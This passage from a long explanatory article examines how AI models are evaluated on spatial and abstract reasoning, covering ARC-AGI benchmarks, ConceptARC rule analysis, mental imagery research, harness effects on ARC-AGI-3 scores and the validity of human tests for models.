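Brown and colleagues then removed the 54 percent of VSI-Bench questions whose answers were easiest to predict. The trained model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with them fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it unchanged. The remaining questions depend more on the videos, but they include a different mix of question types, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

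Procedural generation makes this kind of training easy. Mind's Eye comes with 20,000 training items generated by the same programs as its test items. A model trained on them might learn to fold and rotate, or it might learn how those programs tend to place a hole or choose a distractor. Testing it on paper folding items from a different generator would help show which it had learned.

### Knowing the format of ARC

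Hidden test tasks are meant to stop models from memorizing ARC's answers, but developers can still train models on the public tasks, which have the same format and similar rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, such training is now affecting scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently been trained on enough ARC material to recognize the format. ARC Prize's software gives models rows of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or any colours, yet Gemini's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to them. ARC Prize believes that this familiarity helps models, but can't say by how much, or whether developers trained on ARC data deliberately.

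Knowing that 3 means green doesn't reveal the rule of a new task, but familiarity probably helps indirectly, by teaching a model which kinds of rule ARC's designers like. A model that has seen hundreds of puzzles about enclosed areas and falling objects has fewer hypotheses to consider than one that has seen none.

One way to test for familiarity is to change something that shouldn't matter. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, a paper they have since revised with newer results, replaced each digit in the public evaluation tasks with a symbol. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 3 became an at sign. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

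| Tasks | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 is large and appeared in both runs. Beger and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has adapted too closely to the usual digits, but models may handle rows of digits better than rows of punctuation whether or not they have trained on ARC. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for magenta and 6 for green, would be a better test because it would change only which color each digit stands for. Even with symbols, GPT-5.2 solved about two thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so most of its success didn't depend on the digits.

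Familiarity can also mislead a model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that both models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger, and chose their moves as if they were playing those games.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also look at the whole puzzle, find a real pattern in it and still miss the concept the puzzle is about. To find out how often this happens, Beger and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the answer. They distinguish performance, what a solver is observed to do, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure.

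They used ConceptARC, the set of simple ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept, and counted each of its 480 test inputs as a task. The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025. Each received the puzzles either as rows of numbers or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code. These are the percentages of correct output grids on a single attempt:

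| Solver | Text | Images | Text with Python | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 6.7 | 67.9 | 18.1 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | – |

At medium effort, o3 did slightly better from text than people did from images, but it scored only 5.6 percent from images. Python improved its score on images, probably because it could measure the grid with image-processing code. Some of the differences between models come from formatting. Claude's score would rise from 60.2 to 72.5 percent if correct grids in the wrong format were accepted.

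The human score is also for first attempts. When Moskvichev and colleagues gave people three attempts, they solved about 91 percent on average. Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on 48 of the tasks. Their figures imply that it solved between 81 and 85 percent of them at least once, so o3's small lead over people might disappear if both had three attempts.

The team then read the rules and sorted them into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples but relies on something else. A wrong rule doesn't fit the examples. When four annotators independently sorted 192 of the rules, pairs of annotators agreed on about 85 percent of them on average.

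Many unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours. In one puzzle about above and below, o3 wrote that the colour with the largest number should overwrite the other colour above it. This worked because the colour that was out of place happened to have the larger number in both examples. Someone looking at the coloured picture would not notice this pattern. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the shape at the bottom of the pile as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. A partly covered shape often does, but the rule would fail if a thin shape lay on top.

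When o3 worked from text with Python available, 72.7 percent of its correct grids came with an intended rule, 20.9 percent with an unintended one and 6.3 percent with a wrong one. For people, the figures were 91.1, 3.9 and 5.0 percent, excluding the 19 percent of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

Models sometimes gave the intended rule and then drew the wrong grid, so a fair comparison has to include those cases. Combining the published percentages gives the share of all 480 tasks on which each model stated the intended rule:

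| Model, with Python | Correct grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended concept, by 18 and 14 points. It did not overstate this for Claude, which drew many wrong grids after stating the right rule. When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy understated how often all three models had found the concept, because they often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49 percent of o3's answers from images and 77 percent of Gemini's.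 Gemini scored only 5.8 percent on these puzzles, although it described the intended rule on almost a quarter of them.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

A solver who finds a pattern that fits every example, and uses it to produce the right grid, has done some reasoning. The examples don't identify the pattern the designer had in mind. The models also received numbers, so looking for numerical patterns was reasonable. Beger and colleagues don't call the unintended rules incorrect, and they acknowledge that people given the same numbers might have used similar rules, which nobody has tested.

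The objection is good if the claim is only that a model can find patterns in data, but weaker if the claim is that the model understands a concept such as "above", because a rule about colour numbers fails when someone recolours the puzzle.

The unintended rules were also much less reliable, even though both kinds of rule fitted all the examples. Based on the published percentages, o3 drew the correct grid on about 96 percent of the text tasks where it stated an intended rule, but on only 55 percent of those where it stated an unintended one. For Gemini, the figures were 95 and 54 percent. Counting only correct grids hides this difference because it leaves out the tasks where a model stated an unintended rule and drew the wrong grid.

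### Are the stated rules the ones the models used?

All of this depends on the rules the models wrote down, and a model may write a rule it didn't use to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of input.

A match shows that the rule describes the answer, not that the rule produced it. A model could work out the grid in some other way and then write a rule to fit. Intended rules and correct grids tend to occur together, but this could happen even if models wrote their rules afterwards, because a rule written to fit a wrong grid would rarely be the intended one. Rules can also change between runs. Over three runs on the same tasks, o3's rule stayed in the same group only 54 percent of the time, although the overall shares were stable. The percentages are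 therefore better evidence about a model's general tendencies than about how it solved any particular puzzle. People's explanations have the same weakness, and the human study collected them only after a correct answer.

Designers can avoid relying on explanations by testing the same concept in many ways. Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC this way. They admit that a few of its tasks have shortcuts, such as when the right answer is an exact copy of the input, but a shortcut is unlikely to work on most of the tasks for a concept. The same approach can test a suspected rule directly. In the puzzle about above and below, a tester could swap the two colour numbers and leave every shape in place. A solver that relies on position would make the same change to the grid as before, while one that relies on the larger number would overwrite the wrong colour.

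## Does it matter how a model reaches the answer?

A model can use a sound method to answer a rotation item correctly without picturing anything turning. For example, it could write down the coordinates of an object's corners, calculate where a rotation would take them and compare the results with the options. That is acceptable if the tester only wants to know whether the model can solve rotation items. But the score alone can't show whether the model does what people do when they imagine an object turning, and psychologists have been arguing since the 1970s about what that is.

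### Are mental images like pictures?

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that a mental image is laid out like a picture, so it preserves the distances and directions between the parts of an object. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that the thinking behind an image consists of propositions, or statements such as "the hole is above the crease". Such a statement can leave open how far the hole is from the crease, while a picture has to show a particular distance.

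In 1978, Kosslyn and two colleagues had people memorize a map of an imaginary island and then imagine a speck moving from one landmark to another. People took longer when the landmarks were farther apart, as if they were scanning a real map. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer journeys take more time, so when asked to imagine a longer journey they make it last longer, whatever form their thoughts take. The same reply applies to Shepard and Metzler's rotation times, which is one reason the straight line in their results didn't end the argument.

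McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, describe the debate as largely settled in favour of pictures for most people, although Kosslyn himself co-wrote the review they cite. They think research on aphantasia has reopened it. People with aphantasia, 1 to 4 percent of the population, report no conscious mental imagery. If tasks like mental rotation required a conscious picture, these people should fail them, but they do about as well as everyone else.

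There are several possible explanations for how people with aphantasia solve rotation items. They often say that they reason in words, but people in general have poor insight into how they reach their answers. They may have images that they aren't conscious of. Or they may lack only object imagery (what things look like) and still have spatial imagery (where things are), which is mostly what a rotation item requires. On any of these explanations, a correct answer to a rotation item isn't proof of a conscious picture, even when a person gives it.

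### Building images from words

McCarty and Morales gave people and language models a task that psychologists had thought required mental imagery. The solver follows instructions for building a figure and then says what it looks like. In one item, the solver starts with a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. McCarty and Morales took 12 of the 60 items from a 1989 study by Finke, Pinker and Farah. They invented the other 48, so those could not have been in any model's training data.

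McCarty and Morales recruited 100 adults online. Each person heard recordings of 15 of the 60 items and was told not to draw, while the models received all 60 as text. Because one figure can look like several things, online raters judged how well each answer described a drawing of the finished figure, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The raters kept giving high marks to literal answers such as "bd", so the two researchers also rated every answer themselves. The final score is the average of the two sets of ratings.

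| Solver | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 (2025), high reasoning effort | 3.35 |
| o3-pro (2025) | 3.31 |
| o3 (2025) | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 2.04 |

Three of the top four models beat people by McCarty and Morales's own standard, though they write that all four did. The exception was o3, whose p-value was .0067. They required a p-value below .0028 because they compared many models with people. Most of the models outside the top four did worse than people, including all four open-weight ones.

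McCarty and Morales infer from these results that language alone may be enough for a task that seemed to need pictures. They point out that GPT-5 did better the more it reasoned in text, and that drawing didn't help. Vivid imagery didn't seem to help people either. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about it didn't correlate significantly with performance (r = −0.17), and the one participant with the lowest possible score had the fifth-best result of the hundred.

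A model that reasons in text has a written record of every step, while the human participants had to hold the whole figure in memory. Some of the models' lead over people could come from having that record.

The inference about language also goes further than the evidence. Reading and writing text doesn't mean that a model's internal numbers work like sentences. McCarty and Morales acknowledge that even models trained only on text can form internal representations that match a spatial layout, and the leading models have also trained on images. The study comes closest to testing the effect of image training when it compares Qwen 3, a text model, with Qwen 3 VL, a related model that takes images. They scored 1.58 and 1.99. The difference wasn't significant, but both scores were so near the bottom of the scale that a floor effect could have hidden a real difference.

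The study does support a narrower conclusion that still weakens the old view of the task. If at least one system can name these figures without any known use of a picture, then naming them correctly can't by itself prove that a solver used one, though people may still do so.

### Do pictures of the steps help?

When o3 had to generate an image at each step, its score fell from 3.13 to 2.77. The scores of two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not change significantly. Image generators often put parts in the wrong place, so errors in its own drawings may have misled o3. Accurate drawings can help, as they did for GPT-4o in PureSpace.

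Li, Bigverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding Spatial Cognition*, tested the effect of accurate pictures more systematically. Their benchmark, STARE, has about 4,000 items, and for four kinds of item the solver sometimes receives pictures of the intermediate steps. In a transformation item, for instance, the pictures show the shape after every step except the last. The table gives scores in percent without and with these pictures. GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024.

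| Items | Guessing | GPT-4o | o1 | People | People's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat transformations | 25 | 71.2 → 82.7 | 81.8 → 87.7 | 95.0 → 97.0 | 17.1 → 11.1 s |
| Transformations in depth | 25 | 65.5 → 68.4 | 67.9 → 71.6 | 96.0 → 97.5 | 14.4 → 11.8 s |
| Cube nets | about 50 | 50.3 → 52.2 | 51.3 → 53.4 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 15.4 → 6.0 s |
| Tangrams | about 50 | 52.5 → 51.5 | 55.3 → 53.2 | 87.5 → 94.0 | 28.9 → 17.1 s |

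The human participants were only two undergraduates, but as in Shepard and Metzler's experiment, their response times give evidence about their method. On cube nets, the pictures saved them more than nine seconds per item without changing their accuracy, as we would expect if they normally work through the folds one at a time and the pictures let them skip part of that work.

Li and colleagues conclude that models can't effectively simulate these steps. On the cube nets, both models stayed close to chance even when they could see the folding, so they apparently also couldn't use a simulation they were given. The gains on flat transformations are easier to explain, because a picture of the shape after the second of three steps leaves only one step to work out.

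Changes in the cube net and tangram scores need particular care because STARE uses F1 for these yes-or-no items. F1 combines the share of a solver's yes answers that are right with the share of valid items that it says yes to. Under the usual definition, someone who guesses on a balanced set, and says yes to a share q of the items, scores

F1 = q/(q + 0.5)

The study's largest gain from pictures was on tangrams, where Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's score rose from 39.8 to 62.8 percent. A model that guessed at random would show the same gain if it answered yes 84 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. Plain accuracy would have shown whether the model got better at tangrams or just answered yes more often.

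A model can also give its answer as a picture. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 items from BabyVision to make BabyVision-Gen, in which the model marks the solution on the image, for example by circling the odd figure or tracing the way through a maze. They reasoned that people solve such puzzles by drawing, and that an answer in words may not show what a model can see.

The best of three image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 percent right. None of the three solved any maze or line-connecting item. The grading seems sound, since the automatic judge agreed with human graders on 269 of Nano Banana Pro's 280 answers. But the low scores can't be compared with BabyVision's, because the models, the items and the grading all differ, and nobody has tested people on the drawing version. The drawing format means models don't have to put a spatial answer into words, but they do have to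 draw accurately, so a model that finds the way out of a maze but draws its line through a wall gets no credit.

### Solving the item with code

A program can solve the worked paper folding item with two folds in just two instructions. For every hole (x, y), it adds one at (x, 4 − y). Then, for every hole it has so far, it adds one at (4 − x, y). This produces the correct set of four holes. A model that writes this program has solved the item, and has arguably shown a better grasp of folding than one that picks the right letter.

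When a model solves a paper-folding test by running code, its score doesn't mean what a person's would. The evidence that paper folding measures spatial visualization comes from people who had no computer. More folds make the task harder for them, while a program can apply a fifth reflection as reliably as the first. The model still has difficulty converting the creases and the hole in the drawing into coordinates, though people find it easy to read them. Code can help with that step too, as it did for o3 on the image version of ConceptARC.

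Taking away the code doesn't make the task the same as the human one either, because a model can do the same arithmetic in its written reasoning. Besides providing tools, the harness (the software around a model during a test) determines what the model remembers, and ARC-AGI-3 has shown that this can make a large difference.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

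The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 115 percent. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6), or about 29 percent.

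The baseline comes from members of the public who had one attempt at each game they played at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, the published counts add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so a score of 100 percent means playing every level as efficiently as a typical successful player. OpenAI researchers estimate that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

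### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts a conversation that grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these scores:

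| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

How much the model reasons heavily affects its score with the standard harness but hardly affects it with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

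An earlier experiment helps to explain the gap. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the standard harness deleted the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. When Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

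People playing these games remember their plan from one move to the next. ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information, which is true of the instructions but not of what they could remember. In this respect, the adapter is closer to the human test than the standard harness is.

Constantin's headline is too strong, however. The adapter supplies memory but no strategy for the games. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games with its reasoning preserved, while Astra scored 99.9 percent on the harder hidden ones, so most of that difference must come from the model. As Constantin explains, much of the coverage mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 percent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent figure in its opening paragraph.

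Newer models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent without, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 percent. Which model ranks first could therefore depend on whether an adapter is used.

### Why not always use the best harness?

ARC Prize uses a plain harness mainly because people can build their own understanding of the games into a more elaborate one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three of the public games and that ARC Prize then tried on others. On a variant of one game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0 with and without the harness. ARC Prize takes this as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games.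 But BP35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, who solved it in only two of 14 attempts, so its difficulty may partly explain the model's score.

This objection applies more to some harnesses than to others. A strategy written for grid games is useful for little else, but letting a model remember its own reasoning helps with almost any long task, and OpenAI uses the same settings in its ordinary products.

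Harnesses that let a model write code fall somewhere in between. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it and uses it to try out plans before making a move. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35 percent on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the procedure used a stronger setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

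Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler harness that let Claude Opus 5 search a log of the game and run scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts for 25 games, or about 29 per game. The company compares its 99.95 percent with the 30.16 percent Opus 5 scored without the harness. If the lower figure is the official one, it comes from the hidden games rather than these 25, and the harness explains only part of the difference.

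### What the notes reveal

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. For example, it might write that key 1 moves the blue block up until it meets a wall, and that touching red restarts the level. Such notes are propositions in Pylyshyn's sense, but we can't tell from them what form the model's internal numbers take.

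The input may encourage this style, because the model receives each frame as text, as in most tests on the earlier ARC puzzles. The Strands agent finished every level without screenshots. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can explore, work out rules and plan, but not that it can interpret images.

A model's written notes are better evidence of its method than an explanation it gives after answering, because the model has to rely on the notes later in the game. Researchers can also check them against its moves. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 percent. In one common failure, the model got the immediate effect of an action right but the overall theory of the game wrong. The scores alone would not have distinguished this failure from random play.

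### Matching the test to the claim

A claim about what a system can do and a claim about how it does it need different tests. For paper folding, suitable conditions would be:

| Claim | Testing conditions |
|---|---|
| This system can solve folding items | New items, with whatever tools and memory the system has in normal use |
| This model is better at folding than that one | The same tools and memory for both, with results from more than one harness |
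| This model can fold without outside help | No code or drawing tools, at several levels of reasoning effort |
| This model works through the folds in order | Items that differ only in the number or order of folds, with a record of errors and reasoning length |

The last claim is still weaker than saying that the model pictures the sheet. Suppose the length of a model's reasoning increases linearly with the angle in a rotation item. That would be evidence against the model using the coordinate method, which takes the same amount of work at 20 degrees as at 160. But Pylyshyn's objection would apply again, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of people turning things could produce the same pattern without anything like a picture.

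Researchers can learn more by changing part of the model's process than by watching it. In ARC-AGI-3, a tester could alter one of the model's notes, such as by swapping the effects of two keys, and see whether the next moves follow the altered note. In a folding item, researchers could look for the internal numbers that represent the hole's position, shift them, and check whether the holes in the answer move to match. If moving the hole slightly to the left always moved its reflection slightly to the right, the model would at least be using a representation that preserves distance, which is a large part of what Kosslyn meant by a picture.

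## Does a test made for people measure the same ability in a model?

A model that worked through the folds in a paper-folding test one at a time might still lack what psychologists call spatial visualization. Psychologists link the test to that ability because people's scores on it correlate with their scores on other spatial tests, and researchers have to check whether models' scores correlate in a similar way.

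### What makes a test valid for people

Convergent validity means that scores on a test correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability. People who are good at mental rotation, for example, tend to be good at paper folding. Discriminant validity means that the scores correlate only weakly with scores on tests of different abilities. Vandenberg and Kuse, for example, found almost no correlation between mental rotation and verbal ability. Predictive validity means that the scores predict something outside the test. Spatial scores in adolescence, for example, help predict who goes on to work in science and engineering.

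All of this evidence comes from differences between people, and it reflects how people acquire their abilities. Someone who can picture a folded sheet can usually read a technical drawing too, perhaps because both use the same skill. If a developer trained a model on 20,000 folding items and no other spatial tasks, the model's folding score would be weak evidence of how well it reads drawings.

Measurement invariance is the condition that a test works the same way in two groups. In symbols, it requires

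F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

where X is the answer to an item, ξ is the solver's ability, g is the group the solver belongs to and F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know a solver's ability, learning whether it is a person or a model should tell us nothing more about its likely answers.

A pair of questions from SpinBench, a benchmark of rotation and changes of viewpoint, suggests how this can fail. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, showed solvers two photographs of a person who had turned their head, and asked which way the person had turned. One version asks for the direction from the person's own point of view and the other from the viewer's. These are the percentages of correct answers, converted from chance-corrected scores for the models:

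| Solver | Person's own view | Viewer's view |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 17% | 97% |

Gemini almost always identified which way the head had turned, but it answered from the viewer's side even when the question asked for the other. Its average across the two versions was therefore 57 percent, close to what guessing would produce. It scored 35 points higher than people on the viewer's version and 64 points lower on the other, and no single level of "rotation ability" would explain both results. People's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 points on the viewer's version among only 12 participants. Some of them may have misread the question, so a few could have answered much as Gemini did.

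### Should researchers stop giving models human tests?

In *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests...*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. They argue that test designers choose and score items using data from a particular population, so the scores lose their meaning outside it. Psychologists already accept this for people, and wouldn't use a university entrance test to assess young children.

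Their worked example comes from a personality questionnaire. They assume that an answer X depends on a trait ξ according to

X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a constant, ε is noise and λ, the factor loading, is the strength of the link between trait and answer. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive, which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people the loading was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36 percent of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of OpenAI's GPT-4 it was 0.25, or about 6 percent.

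This evidence is weaker than it appears. The 100 runs came from one model, so they differed only because its words are sampled partly at random, whereas the loading is supposed to reflect lasting differences between people. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. Testing many different models would be a fairer comparison, but it is unclear what sample would be representative, since thousands of published models are derived from a few originals.

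Ability tests also differ from personality tests in that their items have correct answers. A model that gives the correct answer to a paper folding item has solved it, whatever its internal process. The heart rate comparison applies only when someone goes further and claims that the model has spatial visualization. Sühr and colleagues do not object to using benchmarks to rank models, which they consider useful for tracking progress.

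Chollet's more practical objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) was that developers can see what kinds of task a human intelligence test contains, work out the solutions themselves and program them in. He proposed using the methods of psychological testing to design new tests for AI, and offered ARC as a first attempt.

Freiesleben would keep the human theory as a starting point. Before building a benchmark, researchers would write down how the ability should relate to others, using an established theory such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It arranges human abilities in three layers, with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The researchers would then test many models and check whether the correlations match the relations they wrote down.

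Freiesleben starts with people mainly because readers will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. Models are also convenient subjects, because the same model can take hundreds of tests, which few people would agree to do. But a theory based on people may not fit models, and Freiesleben recommends suspecting the benchmark first when the data contradict the theory. This is sensible while benchmarks are poorly made, but if researchers always did it, they would never discover any difference in how abilities are organized in people and models.

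Human tests can also be useful without the claim that they measure a human trait in a model. Psychologists have spent a century designing items that differ in one respect at a time, and such items can reveal what makes a model fail. Zhang and colleagues use items this way in SpinBench. In one question, a clamp is in front and a marker behind it, and the model has to say which would look closer from the back of the scene. One version states the positions in words, so the model doesn't have to read them from the picture. Even then, 16 of 39 models scored below chance, while seven scored above 95 percent. Four models were right less than 10 percent of the time, which is far too low for guessing between two options, so they must have been giving the answer for the front view.

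Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, make a related argument for using abstract logic problems. A model that remembers a theorem can answer a question about it without reasoning, so they use problems where stored knowledge is little help. Stored knowledge could also be little help with the plain shapes in a matrix puzzle, unless the model has trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

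The SpinBench result about the clamp would still hold despite the objections of Sühr and colleagues, because it describes what models do under two conditions and requires no assumption about human traits. Zhang and colleagues would need the kind of correlations Freiesleben asks for before they could conclude that a model lacks "perspective taking" in the psychologist's sense.

### How often do benchmark designers check validity?

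In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. They started with 2,189 articles that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and 29 experts assessed the 445 that qualified. The percentages below are shares of those 445 articles.

| What the article did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what it was trying to measure | 78.2% |
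| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared its results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

"Some evidence" could be quite modest, such as an argument that the tasks resemble real work. Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones, which is the closest any of this evidence comes to a test of convergent validity. The exact percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

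The review covers benchmarks for every kind of ability, so spatial benchmarks may do better or worse than its average. Mind's Eye, for example, has a definition, a human baseline and statistical tests, but its scores are still hard to interpret. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring unrelated skills, such as following a required answer format, so designers can tell how much these skills affect the score.

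### Are the same items hard for people and models?

Zhang and colleagues examined whether the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. For each of the 51 question types in their benchmark, SpinBench, they compared the average time people took to answer with the average accuracy of 37 models. People's times ranged from 2 seconds, for spotting which of four pictures shows a different object, to 33 seconds, for choosing how a scene with hidden objects would look from behind. The correlation was −0.54, so models tended to do worse on the question types that took people longer.

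Zhang and colleagues conclude that SpinBench captures difficulty that people and models share. The two are related, but only loosely. With a correlation of −0.54, people's response times account for about 29 percent of the variation in the models' accuracy. Part of this correlation could come from the format, because some questions have two options while others have three or four, and the accuracy scores were not adjusted for guessing. Extra pictures take people longer to look through and also lower the score a model would get by guessing. The format can't explain the whole correlation, however, because people answered some of the four-picture questions fastest of all.

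The response times also reflect things other than spatial difficulty. People took 25 seconds to answer one kind of question when it stated the objects' positions, which gave them more to read, and 17 seconds when they had to find the positions in the picture. Practice probably mattered too. In all four pairs of questions about an object's or person's left or right side, the "left" version took longer (11.4 seconds against 6.7 for cars, for example). The left side shouldn't be harder, but participants may have seen the "left" questions first and been faster by the time they reached the "right" ones. These effects make the times noisier, so the true relation could be stronger than −0.54.

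Even if item difficulty correlated perfectly between people and models, the items might be hard for different reasons, just as small print is hard for both a tired reader and a cheap scanner. In PureSpace, many models did better on the items that people found harder, so the same items aren't always hard for both.

### Do spatial tests agree with each other?

If spatial benchmarks measure one ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Zhang and colleagues compared SpinBench with four other spatial benchmarks. The intervals in the last column follow from the published correlations and the number of models:

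| Compared with | Models | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 8 | −0.09 | −0.75 to 0.66 |
| ViewSpatial-Bench | 7 | 0.46 | −0.45 to 0.90 |
| OmniSpatial | 12 | 0.46 | −0.16 to 0.82 |
| SpaCE-10 | 9 | 0.10 | −0.61 to 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues take the weak correlations as a sign that SpinBench measures something the other tests miss. A psychologist might instead worry that tests with similar names measure different things. There are too few models to tell which interpretation is right, since the interval for every correlation includes both zero and a fairly strong relationship.

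Two newer benchmarks allow a better comparison. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, built by Elorian and Scale AI, has 522 open questions about photographs and short videos, each asking for something the picture implies but doesn't show. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives the example of a striped flag against the sky. The wind is blowing towards the camera, but three leading models each answered in all three attempts that it was blowing from right to left. Other questions ask whether two more books would fit on a shelf, or why someone has stopped running after a bus.

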